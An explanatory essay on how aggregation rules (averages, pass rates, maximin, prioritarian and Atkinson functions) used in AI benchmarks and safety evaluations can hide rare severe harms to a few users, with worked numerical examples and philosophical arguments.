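# Combining individual harms into one score, and which rules keep rare severe harms visible

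## From many individual harms to one score

An aggregation rule turns a list of outcomes, one per person, into one score or ranking. Welfare economists use such rules to compare policies that help some people and hurt others, and risk managers in finance use similar rules to compare portfolios. AI developers also use them, usually without calling them that, whenever they average a model's results over many test questions or users. The choice of rule matters most when a change brings a small gain to nearly everyone and a severe harm to a few.

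Suppose an assistant has a million users, and each starts at a well-being level of 1,000, where the level is a number for how well off a person is. The developer is considering two updates. Version A would raise everyone to 1,001. Version B would raise 999,900 users to 1,001.1 but drop the other 100 to 500.

The average is 1,001 for A and about 1,001.05 for B, so a developer who releases the version with the higher average releases B. B's average is higher because its total gains exceed its total losses. Compared with A, 999,900 people each gain 0.1 under B, or 99,990 in all, and 100 people each lose 501, or 50,100 in all.

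### Benchmark scores and rewards

A benchmark is a standardized set of test tasks. The developer runs the system on many questions, called instances, and scores each answer, for example 1 for a correctly classified image and 0 for a misclassified one. A single figure, such as percentage accuracy, then summarizes the scores.

A reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to a model's output. Training adjusts the model to raise the average reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict people's ratings or comparisons of answers. Benchmark averages influence which version a company releases, but average rewards shape the version itself, so training can introduce a trade like the one in version B before anyone compares two candidates.

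Researchers were criticizing single scores before today's assistants existed. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software that classifies faces as male or female. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) used it as their leading example in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*. A system with 90% accuracy overall misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. They added that testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would raise its accuracy. They recommended publishing breakdowns and the result for every instance, and cited an analysis that found full results in only 4% of papers at leading AI venues.

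In medical imaging, this problem is called "hidden stratification". *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose high overall accuracy hides its consistent failure to detect a rare, aggressive cancer. In both cases, somebody could name the neglected group and check it separately. But the 100 users in version B may have nothing in common that an evaluator could have listed in advance, in which case a breakdown by group will not find them.

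### Where the harm drops out of the score

Four choices determine how outcomes for the 100 users affect the release decision: the scale for each outcome, the unit counted, the rule that combines the units, and the sample on which the developer computes the score. Any of these choices can make the harm disappear from the score.

Safety tests of AI models often use a pass/fail scale. The primary metric for harmful requests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. Anthropic likewise reports harmless response rates for Claude Opus 5. On this scale, a user at 500 and a user at 999 each count as one failure.

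Suppose "pass" means "no worse off than at the start". Version A then passes 100% of the time and version B 99.99%, so the pass rate ranks A first if it is reported with enough digits. In a table with three decimals, the format used in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), both score 1.000. Even with more digits, B ties with a hypothetical version that left 100 users at 999, a loss few would notice.

A capped score does the same to everything below its floor. With a floor of 990, B's average rises to about 1,001.10, because the scale records a 500-point loss as a 10-point loss.

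A scale can also give severe outcomes nearly equal scores, which is easier to undo than giving them identical ones. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three AI judges to rate the answers of eleven language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and combined four kinds of harm into one score between 0 and 1. Over the worst 5% of prompts, ten of the eleven models averaged above 0.96, and two Llama models tied at 0.998. On a logarithmic scale with no upper limit, the same two models scored 7.93 and 8.40. The logarithm could separate them because the bounded scores still differed slightly from answer to answer, whereas no later calculation can separate two outcomes that a floor or a pass/fail line has made identical.

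A less obvious choice is whether to count messages, conversations or people. Suppose every user in the example received 200 replies, and two bad replies caused the harm to each of the 100 seriously harmed users. Then one user in 10,000 was seriously harmed, but only one reply in a million was bad. Both figures are accurate, but the second makes the harm look a hundred times rarer.

OpenAI scores different units in different tests. Its standard safety tests score only the final response in a conversation. Its simulated long conversations about mental health score every reply and report the share that comply with policy. GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.901 on the self-harm version of that test, but OpenAI made the test deliberately difficult, so the score doesn't show how often the model complies in ordinary use. It is also hard to tell from the score how many people would be affected. If each conversation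 had ten replies, a score of about 0.9 could mean one bad reply in every conversation, or only bad replies in one conversation out of ten. A harm that builds up over weeks without any single reply breaking a policy would not lower the score.

The aggregation rule applies only after this. Even if the developer has a complete and accurate list of all million levels, the average still ranks B above A. A different rule can reverse that ranking. Maximin ranks outcomes only by the level of the worst-off person, so it compares 500 with 1,001 and puts A first.

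Even maximin can miss rare harms when the developer tests only a sample of users. If the developer tries version B on 1,000 randomly chosen users, the probability of missing all 100 harmed users is about 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or 90%. The worst-off user in a sample that misses them is at 1,001.1, so maximin ranks B first. The developer needs a sample of about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one harmed user.

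Chance affects the model's replies as well as the choice of users, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that in many cases a model that counts as safe rarely produces harmful outputs, but would still produce some at the scale of a deployed product.

Testers can search for bad cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. OpenAI builds its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), direct testing on a fixed distribution of prompts preserves how common each behaviour is but loses resolution on rare events. A deliberate search finds rare events but doesn't show how common they are. To learn that version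 B leaves one user in 10,000 at 500, a developer has to find the rare case and measure how often it occurs.

So a better aggregation rule can repair only the loss that happens when harms are combined, which is one of the four. It cannot restore a severity that the scale erased or a person whom nobody sampled. It also makes the other three choices matter more. The floor at 990 changed B's average by only 0.05, but it changes B's maximin score from 500 to 990. Rules that give heavy weight to the worst cases depend on good data about a handful of people, for whom data is scarcest.

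### The main rules and the comparisons they rely on

The rules fall into four main families:

- The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, or by the average when the population is fixed.
- Prioritarian rules also add up well-being, after a transformation that makes a unit count for more the worse off its recipient is.
- Maximin ranks by the worst-off person alone, and leximin breaks ties with the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on.
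- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from the theory of financial risk, averages over the worst share of cases, for instance the worst 1%.

All of these rules take a list of numbers as given. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-being measurement*, describe the step before this, in which a well-being measure converts outcomes into lists of numbers comparable between people. Comparable means that 500 for one user stands for the same condition as 500 for another. This assumption is strong but hard to do without. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recount that Kenneth Arrow proved no satisfactory rule of this kind exists if we have only each person's own ranking of the alternatives. Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels does not help either if we cannot compare one person with another.

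Different rules for combining harms require different kinds of comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels, of gains and losses, and of position relative to a fixed zero point.

| Rule | What must be comparable between people | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin, leximin | Levels | A user at 500 is worse off than a user at 1,001 |
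| Utilitarian | Gains and losses | A loss of 501 equals 5,010 gains of 0.1 |
| Head-count | Which side of a line each person is on | 100 users end below their starting level of 1,000 |
| Prioritarian | Levels, gains and losses, and the zero point | A user at 500 has half the well-being of a user at 1,000 |

Prioritarianism needs a meaningful zero because moving the zero can change which outcome ranks higher. If the transformation is the square root, two people at 0 and 9 score 0 + 3 = 3, while two people who are both at 4 score 2 + 2 = 4, so the equal pair ranks higher. Adding 100 to every level changes only where the scale starts, but the scores become 20.44 for the unequal pair and 20.40 for the equal pair, which reverses the ranking. The same shift doesn't change CVaR rankings, because every average moves by the same amount. CVaR still needs comparable levels to identify the worst cases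 and comparable differences to average them.

The head-count rule in the table ranks outcomes by how many people fall below a line, and economists use it as a simple measure of poverty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rates it as less compelling than maximin or the utilitarian rule, though it needs much less information. A pass/fail safety score works the same way, and needing less information is probably part of its appeal. Two reviewers can agree that a reply broke a policy without agreeing on how much worse it was than another bad reply. They also need no theory of well-being, and most AI tests do not use one. These tests score replies, and a policy violation is at best a rough proxy for what happened to the person who read the reply.

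### Copying the population

Replication invariance requires a ranking to stay the same when the whole population is copied any number of times. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, uses u and v for two lists of well-being levels for the same number of people, and k∗u for the list containing k copies of u. The condition is that u is at least as good as v exactly when k∗u is at least as good as k∗v. Zoli (2009), in *Variable population welfare and poverty orderings satisfying replication properties*, connects the idea to a principle that the economist Hugh Dalton proposed in 1920.

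Every per-user average has this property. If the levels of n people add up to S, the average is S/n. With k copies of the population, the sum is kS and the number of people is kn, so the average is still S/n. Rates also have the property, so 100 harmed users in a million and 100,000 in a billion both give a rate of 0.01%. All four families above have it too. Maximin does because copying people does not change the level of the worst-off.

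Averages and rates meet a stronger condition, because the score stays the same as well as the ranking. If the assistant grows from a million users to a billion and the proportions hold, version B leaves 100,000 people at 500, up from 100, and still averages about 1,001.05. A developer who tracks only the average can't tell that the number of badly harmed people has grown a thousandfold.

It is debatable whether this is a defect. One argument for replication invariance is that if A is the better choice for one town, it would be odd for B to be the better choice for two identical towns taken together. But Hassoun (2014), in *Variable Population Poverty Comparisons*, shows that the condition, which economists generally treat as harmless, conflicts with other plausible requirements on poverty measures. This reopens the question of whether to count the proportion of people in poverty or their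 absolute number. The condition also limits the options of anyone who objects to version B. Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), showed that people who accept the condition and refuse to let tiny gains for many well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off have to accept maximin.

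## When sums and averages register a severe harm

If w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are the well-being levels of n people, the utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

or, for a fixed population, by the average, W/n. When outcomes are uncertain, the rule multiplies each possible total by its probability and adds up the results.

A sum counts each unit of well-being equally, whoever gains or loses it, so more severe harms lower the total more. If each of the 100 users who lose under version B loses one more unit, B's total falls by 100 units. But the ranking changes only when the total losses exceed the total of the small gains.

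The majority gains a total of 99,990 units more under B than under A, or 999.9 for each of the 100. B therefore has the higher average as long as each of the 100 ends with more than 1,001 − 999.9 = 1.1 units. B still ranks first if each of them keeps only 2 units out of 1,000, which is a loss of nearly everything.

Other changes can also reverse the ranking. A would come out ahead if 200 users, rather than 100, fell to 500, or if B's extra gain for the majority were 0.05 instead of 0.1. In both cases, the ranking changes even though the original 100 users lose the same amount as before. Adding 1,101 users to the majority that gains would put B first even if the 100 ended with nothing.

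### What a cap or a pass mark does

Suppose the developer's measure records no change larger than 5 in either direction. Star ratings have a similar limit, since a user can't give fewer than one star however badly things went. B's total is now 999,900 gains of 1.1 minus 100 losses of 5, which averages about 1.099 per user. The table shows how B's scores vary with what happens to the 100 users. A's scores are 1, 1 and 100% in every case.

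| Level of the 100 users under B | Average gain, no cap | Average gain, capped at ±5 | Share unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1.09979 | 1.09979 | 99.99% |
| 500 | 1.04989 | 1.09939 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 1.00009 | 1.09939 | 99.99% |
| 0 | 0.99989 | 1.09939 | 99.99% |

Once the 100 users fall below 995, further losses don't change the capped average. A would overtake B only if B harmed at least 16,394 users, whether they lost 5 units each or 1,000. A looser cap doesn't help much, because any cap from 5 up to 998.9 keeps B first whatever happens to the 100.

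The pass rate ranks A first, but because it ignores severity, it can produce a badly wrong ranking when both candidates harm someone. Suppose that under a version C, 101 users lose one unit each and everyone else does as well as under B. C's pass rate is 99.9899%, slightly below B's, so B ranks first even though its losses total 50,000 units and C's total 101.

A release threshold has the same weakness. If the developer requires 99.9% of users to be unharmed and then picks the version with the highest capped average, B meets the requirement and would still meet it with 900 more victims.

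### Whether the scale is at fault

A utilitarian can reply that these results don't follow from utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. A score that stops at 5 does not measure well-being. On this defence, a developer who releases B because of a capped score has made a measurement error, and could fix it by using a scale that covers the full severity of the harm and collecting data on everyone affected.

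Missing data can affect the ranking as much as the scale does. Suppose each of the 100 has two close relatives who don't use the assistant, and each relative loses 250 units. That adds 50,000 units to B's losses, for a total of 100,100. The gains total only 99,990, so A ranks first, but an average over users would leave out the relatives and rank B first. Rewards learned from comparisons also rest on incomplete data, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much.

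The defence is right about caps and pass rates, but it doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, which is that even on a perfect scale, gains to some people offset losses to others. Kneer and Viehoff write in *Partial Aggregation* that a fully aggregative view multiplies the severity of a harm by the number of people who suffer it, so enough lesser harms can always outweigh a severe one. Enough short, mild migraines would then matter more than a death. Many philosophers find this so implausible that they reject every view that implies it.

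Some of these critics hold that moral justification must be made person by person. *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) describes a view on which an act's permissibility depends only on its implications for single individuals. Each of the 100 can then object to losing 501 units compared with A, while nobody on the other side can object to losing more than 0.1. Zhang notes that this approach cannot readily explain why numbers seem to matter when lives are at stake on both sides. Limited aggregation, which adds harms together only when each is serious enough compared with the gravest one, is meant to let numbers count in those cases without letting many tiny losses outweigh a severe one.

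### Harsanyi's arguments for adding up

Because offsetting is so unattractive, summing harms needs a justification. Early utilitarians offered little. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi offered two arguments for summing, both based on rational choice under risk.

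The arguments rely on expected utility theory, which concerns choices between lotteries, or gambles with known probabilities. The theory assumes that a person can rank all lotteries without cycles, and that small enough changes in probability don't overturn a strict preference. It also assumes independence, which means that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others doesn't change which of the two the person prefers. If a person's preferences meet these conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

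Harsanyi's first argument imagines an impartial observer who will become one of the people affected, with an equal chance of being each of them. It has three premises:

- Society should rank options as this observer would.
- The observer's preferences obey expected utility theory.
- When the observer imagines being a particular person, with that person's tastes and circumstances, the observer prefers what that person prefers.

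Society should therefore rank options by average utility, (U₁ + … + Uₙ)/n, where Uᵢ is person i's utility. In version B, the observer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending at 500 and otherwise ends at 1,001.1. If utility equals well-being, the expected value is about 1,001.05, so the observer chooses B over a certain 1,001.

Amartya Sen objected to treating utility as well-being. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem using the example of a person who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Suppose we assign this person utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for $0, $500 and $1,000. The first $500 then seems to bring more satisfaction than the second. Cubing the value of every lottery doesn't change how the person ranks them, but it changes the three numbers to 0, 0.216 and 1, so the second $500 now seems to bring more.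 The preferences therefore show the person's attitude to risk, but not how much better off the money makes them.

The argument's conclusion depends on how utility relates to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two people at well-being level 5 with one at 10 and one at 0. If utility rises in proportion to well-being, the two outcomes tie, as a utilitarian would expect. If utility is the square root of well-being, the equal outcome ranks higher, which is a prioritarian result. Likewise, a sufficiently cautious observer would reject version B. John Rawls went further and argued that people ignorant of their place in society would choose by maximin.

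Sen's objection has drawn several replies. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves argues that "well-being" had no single precise scale before decision theory supplied one, just as "a cube twice as big" could mean twice the side, the face area or the volume. On this view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable scale, and his conclusion holds on that scale. Fleurbaey and Mongin, in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015), start from a separate utilitarian ranking of riskless options. They prove that an observer who satisfies the conditions of Harsanyi's second argument must use a weighted version of the utilitarian sum behind that ranking. John Weymark, who developed Sen's criticism formally, accepts in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that one earlier reply identified a feature of expected utility theory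 that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds the reply insufficient.

For a developer, the argument supports adding the numbers if 500 means that a user would be indifferent between that condition for certain and an even chance of 0 or 1,000. It gives no direct reason to add levels taken from a satisfaction survey.

Harsanyi's second argument, the aggregation theorem, dispenses with the observer who might be anyone. He presented it in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a paper that began by conceding that economists had abandoned the naive sum of utilities. Its premises are that each person's preferences obey expected utility theory, that society's ranking does too, and that society respects unanimity. This last condition, the Pareto principle, requires society to be indifferent when everyone is, and to prefer an option that somebody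 prefers and nobody opposes. The theorem concludes that society must rank lotteries by

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

with positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b. Equal weights require a further assumption of impartiality.

A coin flip shows why social value is the sum of individual benefits. Under one plan, Ann and Bob both receive a benefit on heads, and neither does on tails. Under a second plan, only Ann benefits on heads and only Bob on tails. Each person has the same 50% chance under both plans, so both are indifferent, and by the Pareto principle society must be too. Let V be social value, with V(neither) = 0. By expected utility theory, ½V(both) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only), so V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Bob only). The same argument applies to harms.

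Peter Diamond disputed the premise that society's ranking must obey expected utility theory. Suppose an indivisible good, worth 1 to whoever gets it, could go to either of two people with equal claims. The total is 1 whether the first person gets it outright or a coin flip decides, so the sum ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

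Harsanyi replied that people already get their genes and circumstances by lottery, and he saw no reason why an official lottery should be fairer. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, agree that a second draw adds nothing after a fair first one, but they maintain that holding a draw at all can matter. They replace independence with weaker conditions and derive a rule, quadratic in people's utilities, that favours the coin flip. Society must then remember what chances people had, because otherwise the rule would favour another flip after every result.

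So there is a coherent alternative to Harsanyi's premise, but it does little to address concerns about the size of the losses in version B. A fair draw among all million users would resolve Diamond's complaint and still leave 100 people at 500.

The theorem also requires people to agree on probabilities. Suppose Ann gives one scenario a 60% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Under a plan, Ann would gain 20 and Bob would lose 10 in that scenario, and the reverse would happen in the only other one. Both expect to gain 8, so both approve, but only because each thinks the scenario in which they gain is more likely. Mongin and Pivato report that Harsanyi's premises conflict when people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. This problem applies to people who disagree about how risky a new technology is.

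### Headaches against a life

Alastair Norcross defends offsetting without relying on choices under risk. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he argues that killing an innocent person would be permissible if it prevented a large enough finite number of mild headaches, at least for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

He begins with smaller harms. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but it would be absurd to call it worse than billions of headaches, so enough headaches can be worse than a sprain. Enough sprains can be worse than a broken ankle, and so on up through mutilation to death. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death.

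One response is to claim that the chain breaks somewhere, most likely at death, but then a single death would have to be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Another is to give up transitivity. Norcross imagines a trolley driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the ranking is circular, every option is worse than another, and the driver has no permissible choice.

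The argument has a gap if it rests only on the general claim that, for any harm, enough cases of some lesser harm can outweigh it. The steps down in severity could keep shrinking, as in the series 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, and so on, which never falls below 1. To close the gap, Norcross has to name a finite series of harms that reaches headaches, and each comparison has to be convincing on its own.

He also argues that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives but make travel less convenient, and few people think the country is obliged to impose one. Norcross finds no relevant difference between the two cases. The deaths caused by higher limits matter no less because nobody can identify the victims. Not all the victims have accepted the risk, since some are children and others die from the extra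 air pollution. Letting a baby drown in order to catch a train and deliver a headache cure seems just as wrong as killing one, so the objection that higher limits merely let people die also seems to fail.

Version B resembles the speed limit more than the killing, because nobody chooses which 100 users will suffer. But fast roads also get people to work and to hospital, so public acceptance of them is weak evidence that trivial gains alone can justify deaths. Someone could also conclude that speed limits should be lower, though Norcross answers that the same reasoning would lead to a limit of 30 miles per hour and then to abolishing private cars.

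*Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998) reaches a similar conclusion from judgments about risk. If five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying, about five deaths are likely, so one certain death is better. It also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. Together these judgments imply that one death is better than five million such headaches.

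None of this shows that a unit must count the same for everyone. A rule that gave the worst-off users ten times the weight would also let enough small gains outweigh their losses. A utilitarian still needs something like Harsanyi's arguments to show that 999,900 gains of 0.1 are enough to outweigh the losses in version B.

### When extreme outcomes dominate

Removing the cap invites the opposite objection, that rare, extreme outcomes can outweigh everything else in the sum. Even in a small test, one person can reverse the ranking. About 90% of 1,000-user samples include none of the 100 severely harmed users, and in those samples B's average gain is 1.1, compared with A's 1. In a sample that includes exactly one of them, B's average falls to about 0.6.

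Speculative harms are harder still to handle. Suppose B also has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe that would take all 1,000 units from each of eight billion people, a loss of 8 trillion. B's lead over A is 49,890 units. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected loss is 80,000 units and A ranks first. If it is one in a billion, the expected loss is 8,000 and B ranks first. No trial with a million users could distinguish these probabilities, so the ranking depends on a guess. At one in a million, the expected loss would be about seven times B's total gains.

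The same feature produces odd advice for a single person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that adding up well-being across people goes with a neutral attitude to risk in each person's own well-being. On this view, someone with a well-being level of 1,000 should accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling that level and a 49% chance of reducing it to zero. After ten such gambles in a row, the expected level is about 1,219, but the person has a 99.9% chance of having nothing.

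Under expected utility theory, every catastrophe has some probability low enough to accept, so no outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it must decide the choice. But if the scale has no limit, then for any given probability, however low, some harm is large enough to reverse the ranking.

A limit on the scale would stop this but could hide severe harms again. Setting it at the most one person can lose, which is 1,000 here, would keep the harm to the 100 visible, though it wouldn't limit the effect of catastrophes that strike billions. A limit on the total loss would also limit that effect, but once the total reached the limit, further victims would add nothing to the score.

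## Rules that give extra weight to the worse off

The utilitarian rule gives a unit of well-being the same weight whether a person is at level 500 or 1,001, while prioritarian rules give it more weight at 500. Maximin and leximin put the worst-off person ahead of any number of others. The generalized Gini rules weight people by their rank from worst off to best off, regardless of their levels of well-being.

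### The prioritarian rule

A prioritarian score has the form

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Increasing means that more well-being always raises the score, and concave means that each further unit raises it by less than the one before. With the square root, for example, going from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, while going from 99 to 100 adds about 0.05.

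Any such rule satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off person is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them and leaves the total unchanged. If we could take 100 units from a user at 1,001.1 in version B and give them to a user at 500, the two would end at 901.1 and 600. The utilitarian sum would stay the same, but every prioritarian score would rise.

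Economists mostly use one family of functions, named after Anthony Atkinson, who published a study of inequality measurement in 1970:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1

The inequality-aversion parameter γ can be any positive number. At zero the formula gives the utilitarian rule, and as γ grows without limit the ranking approaches leximin, as Adler and Treich (2015) explain in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*. A small gain to someone at level w counts in proportion to w^(−γ). A one-unit gain at level 500 counts about twice as much as one at level 1,001 when γ is 1, four times as much when γ is 2, and eight times as much when γ is 3.

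### How much priority it takes to reject version B

Doubling the weight of the worse-off users is not enough to rank A above B. With γ = 1, each of the 999,900 users who do better under B adds ln(1,001.1) − ln(1,001), or about 0.0000999, to B's lead, for a total of 99.89. Each of the 100 who do worse subtracts ln(1,001) − ln(500), or about 0.694, for a total of 69.41, which leaves B ahead by about 30.5.

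With γ = 2, the function is −1/w. The gains are 999,900 × (1/1,001 − 1/1,001.1) = 0.09978 and the losses are 100 × (1/500 − 1/1,001) = 0.10010. The losses exceed the gains by about a third of one percent, so A ranks higher. With γ = 3, the function is −1/(2w²), and the losses are one and a half times the gains.

| γ | Total gains under B | Total losses under B | Higher score | A wins if the 100 fall below |
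|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 99,990 | 50,100 | B | 1.1 |
| 1 | 99.89 | 69.41 | B | 369 |
| 2 | 0.09978 | 0.10010 | A, barely | 501 |
| 3 | 0.0000997 | 0.0001501 | A | 578 |

The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The last column is probably the most useful for a developer. Moving from the average to the logarithm lowers the loss at which A wins from nearly all of the 100's well-being to about two thirds of it. But a developer could adopt the logarithm, truthfully describe the score as giving priority to the worse off, and still release B.

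A higher γ doesn't solve the problem of numbers either. At γ = 3, B would win if it harmed 66 users instead of 100. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne make the general point that as long as the extra weight is finite, trivial benefits to enough of the best-off people can outweigh a significant benefit to the worst off.

### The case for priority

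Derek Parfit brought the view to philosophers' attention in a 1991 lecture, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. The family can move to the city, where the ill child can get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would do better. Parfit put the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the ill child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, yet many people think the parent may reasonably choose the city.

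Nagel called that an egalitarian choice. Parfit offered a different reason for it, that "benefitting people matters more the worse off these people are". The two reasons differ when someone loses and nobody gains. If inequality is bad in itself, lowering every user of version B to 500 would be an improvement in one respect, because it would make them equal. Parfit called this problem the levelling down objection. A prioritarian, who accepts Parfit's reason, sees no improvement in it. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe because of how high they are, and would even if nobody lived lower down.

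His example also shows that the ranking can change with γ. At γ = 1 the rule adds logarithms, which ranks outcomes by the product of the levels. That product is 225 for the suburb and 200 for the city, so the suburb still ranks higher. At γ = 2 the city ranks slightly higher.

Parfit's altitude comparison corresponds to a formal condition called separability, under which people whose level is the same in two outcomes don't affect how those outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) illustrates it with lists of four people. If (5, 5, 5, 5) ranks above (10, 3, 5, 5), then raising the third person to 80 and the fourth to 30 in both lists must leave the ranking unchanged, because the choice affects only the first two people. Without separability, a choice made today could depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. The condition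 is also convenient, because a developer comparing two updates can ignore everyone the choice doesn't affect.

The utilitarian rule also satisfies separability, as well as continuity, which requires that small enough changes in people's levels never overturn a strict ranking. Only prioritarian rules satisfy these two conditions together with the Pigou–Dalton principle, impartiality between people, and the requirement that any gain that leaves nobody worse off counts as an improvement. Utilitarians and prioritarians therefore disagree over whether to accept Pigou–Dalton.

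The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends the Pigou–Dalton principle by looking at what each person stands to gain or lose. Anyone who is better off in one outcome than in another has a claim to the first. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer, two people have opposing claims with equal amounts at stake. If how well off a person is affects the strength of their claim, the worse-off person's claim is stronger. In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler builds a ranking of outcomes from such gains and losses and argues that it plausibly satisfies Pigou–Dalton.

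A utilitarian can reject that condition and hold that only the size of a gain or loss affects the strength of a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that applying this principle to conflicts between two people leads directly to the utilitarian rule. I doubt further axioms could settle which starting point is better, since each nearly restates the view it supports.

### Objections to prioritarianism

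The economist Partha Dasgupta called the principle ad hoc. John Broome questioned whether it differs from utilitarianism, because relabelling g(w) as well-being turns the prioritarian score into a utilitarian sum. The usual reply is that we should first decide how to measure well-being on independent grounds. If a fall from 1,001 to 500 really is 5,010 times as large as a gain of 0.1, relabelling it as even larger misdescribes what happened to the user, even if the resulting ranking is right.

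Larry Temkin objected to separability. He imagined space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet. He thought they should sacrifice more to do so if everyone else in the universe is better off than the planet's inhabitants than if everyone else is worse off. For a prioritarian, the benefit is worth the same in both cases, though a prioritarian can regret that in the second case the asteroid cannot go to someone poorer.

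Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised a different objection, about choices that affect only one person. Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. One treatment would leave her at 4 or 7, the other at 2 or 10. The second has the higher expected level, 6 against 5.5, but averaging the square roots of the final levels favors the first, 2.323 against 2.288. Some prioritarians accept this result, and some apply the extra weight only when people's interests conflict. Others apply g to each person's expected level, which is the ex ante version of the view.

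### Choosing the parameter and the zero

Parfit left the amount of priority to judgment. One way to choose it is to ask how many units, at most, it would be worth taking from people at 1,000 to give one unit to someone at 500. In the Atkinson family, the answer for small amounts is 2^γ, so a maximum of two units corresponds to γ = 1 and a maximum of eight to γ = 3.

High values of γ also have drawbacks. When γ is above 1, the function g stays below a fixed ceiling, however well off a person becomes. At γ = 2, a fall from 1,001 to 500 subtracts 0.001001 from the score, while any gain to someone starting at 1,001 adds less than 0.000999. So γ = 2, which barely rejects version B, also implies that no benefit to a single user at 1,001, however large, could make up for another user's fall from 1,001 to 500. Some people will accept that, but it is a much stronger claim than the one most of them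 started with. A developer could also pick γ = 2 or 3 just because it ranks A first. That choice would add nothing to the original judgment about A and B, though it would commit the developer in other cases.

The zero point matters as much as γ, because the weights depend on ratios of levels. Moving it leaves every gain and loss unchanged but can reverse the ranking. If we move the zero up by 400, the levels become 601 under A and 601.1 or 100 under B, and the logarithm now ranks A first. If we move it down by 1,000, B ranks first even at γ = 3.

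Adler and Treich treat the choice of zero as an ethical decision. They point out that the weight on a small gain rises towards infinity as its recipient approaches zero, so a person at zero gets absolute priority. How much this matters in practice depends on γ. At γ = 2, A would win if B pushed a single user below about 9.9 and gave everyone else the extra 0.1. With the logarithm, that user would have to fall to about 10⁻⁴⁰, which is effectively zero.

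Adler's reason for using the Atkinson rules despite this drawback is that they are the only prioritarian rules whose rankings stay the same when the unit changes, such as when every number is doubled. Adler (2022), in *Theory of Prioritarianism*, describes one other main family, the Kolm–Pollak rules, in which g(w) = −e^(−kw) for some positive k. Adding a constant to every level doesn't change their rankings, so they need no special zero, but doubling every number can reverse a ranking unless we also halve k. If k stays at 0.002, for example, the rule ranks B first on the original scale but A first on the doubled scale.

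The Atkinson family has a worse problem with severe harms, which can push the level of a person's life below zero. At γ = 1 the score for such a life is undefined. At γ = 2 it is positive, so a user who fell to −10 would raise version B's score by about 0.101, more than all the other users' small gains combined. A developer who ran the formula without checking for negative levels would reward the worst outcomes.

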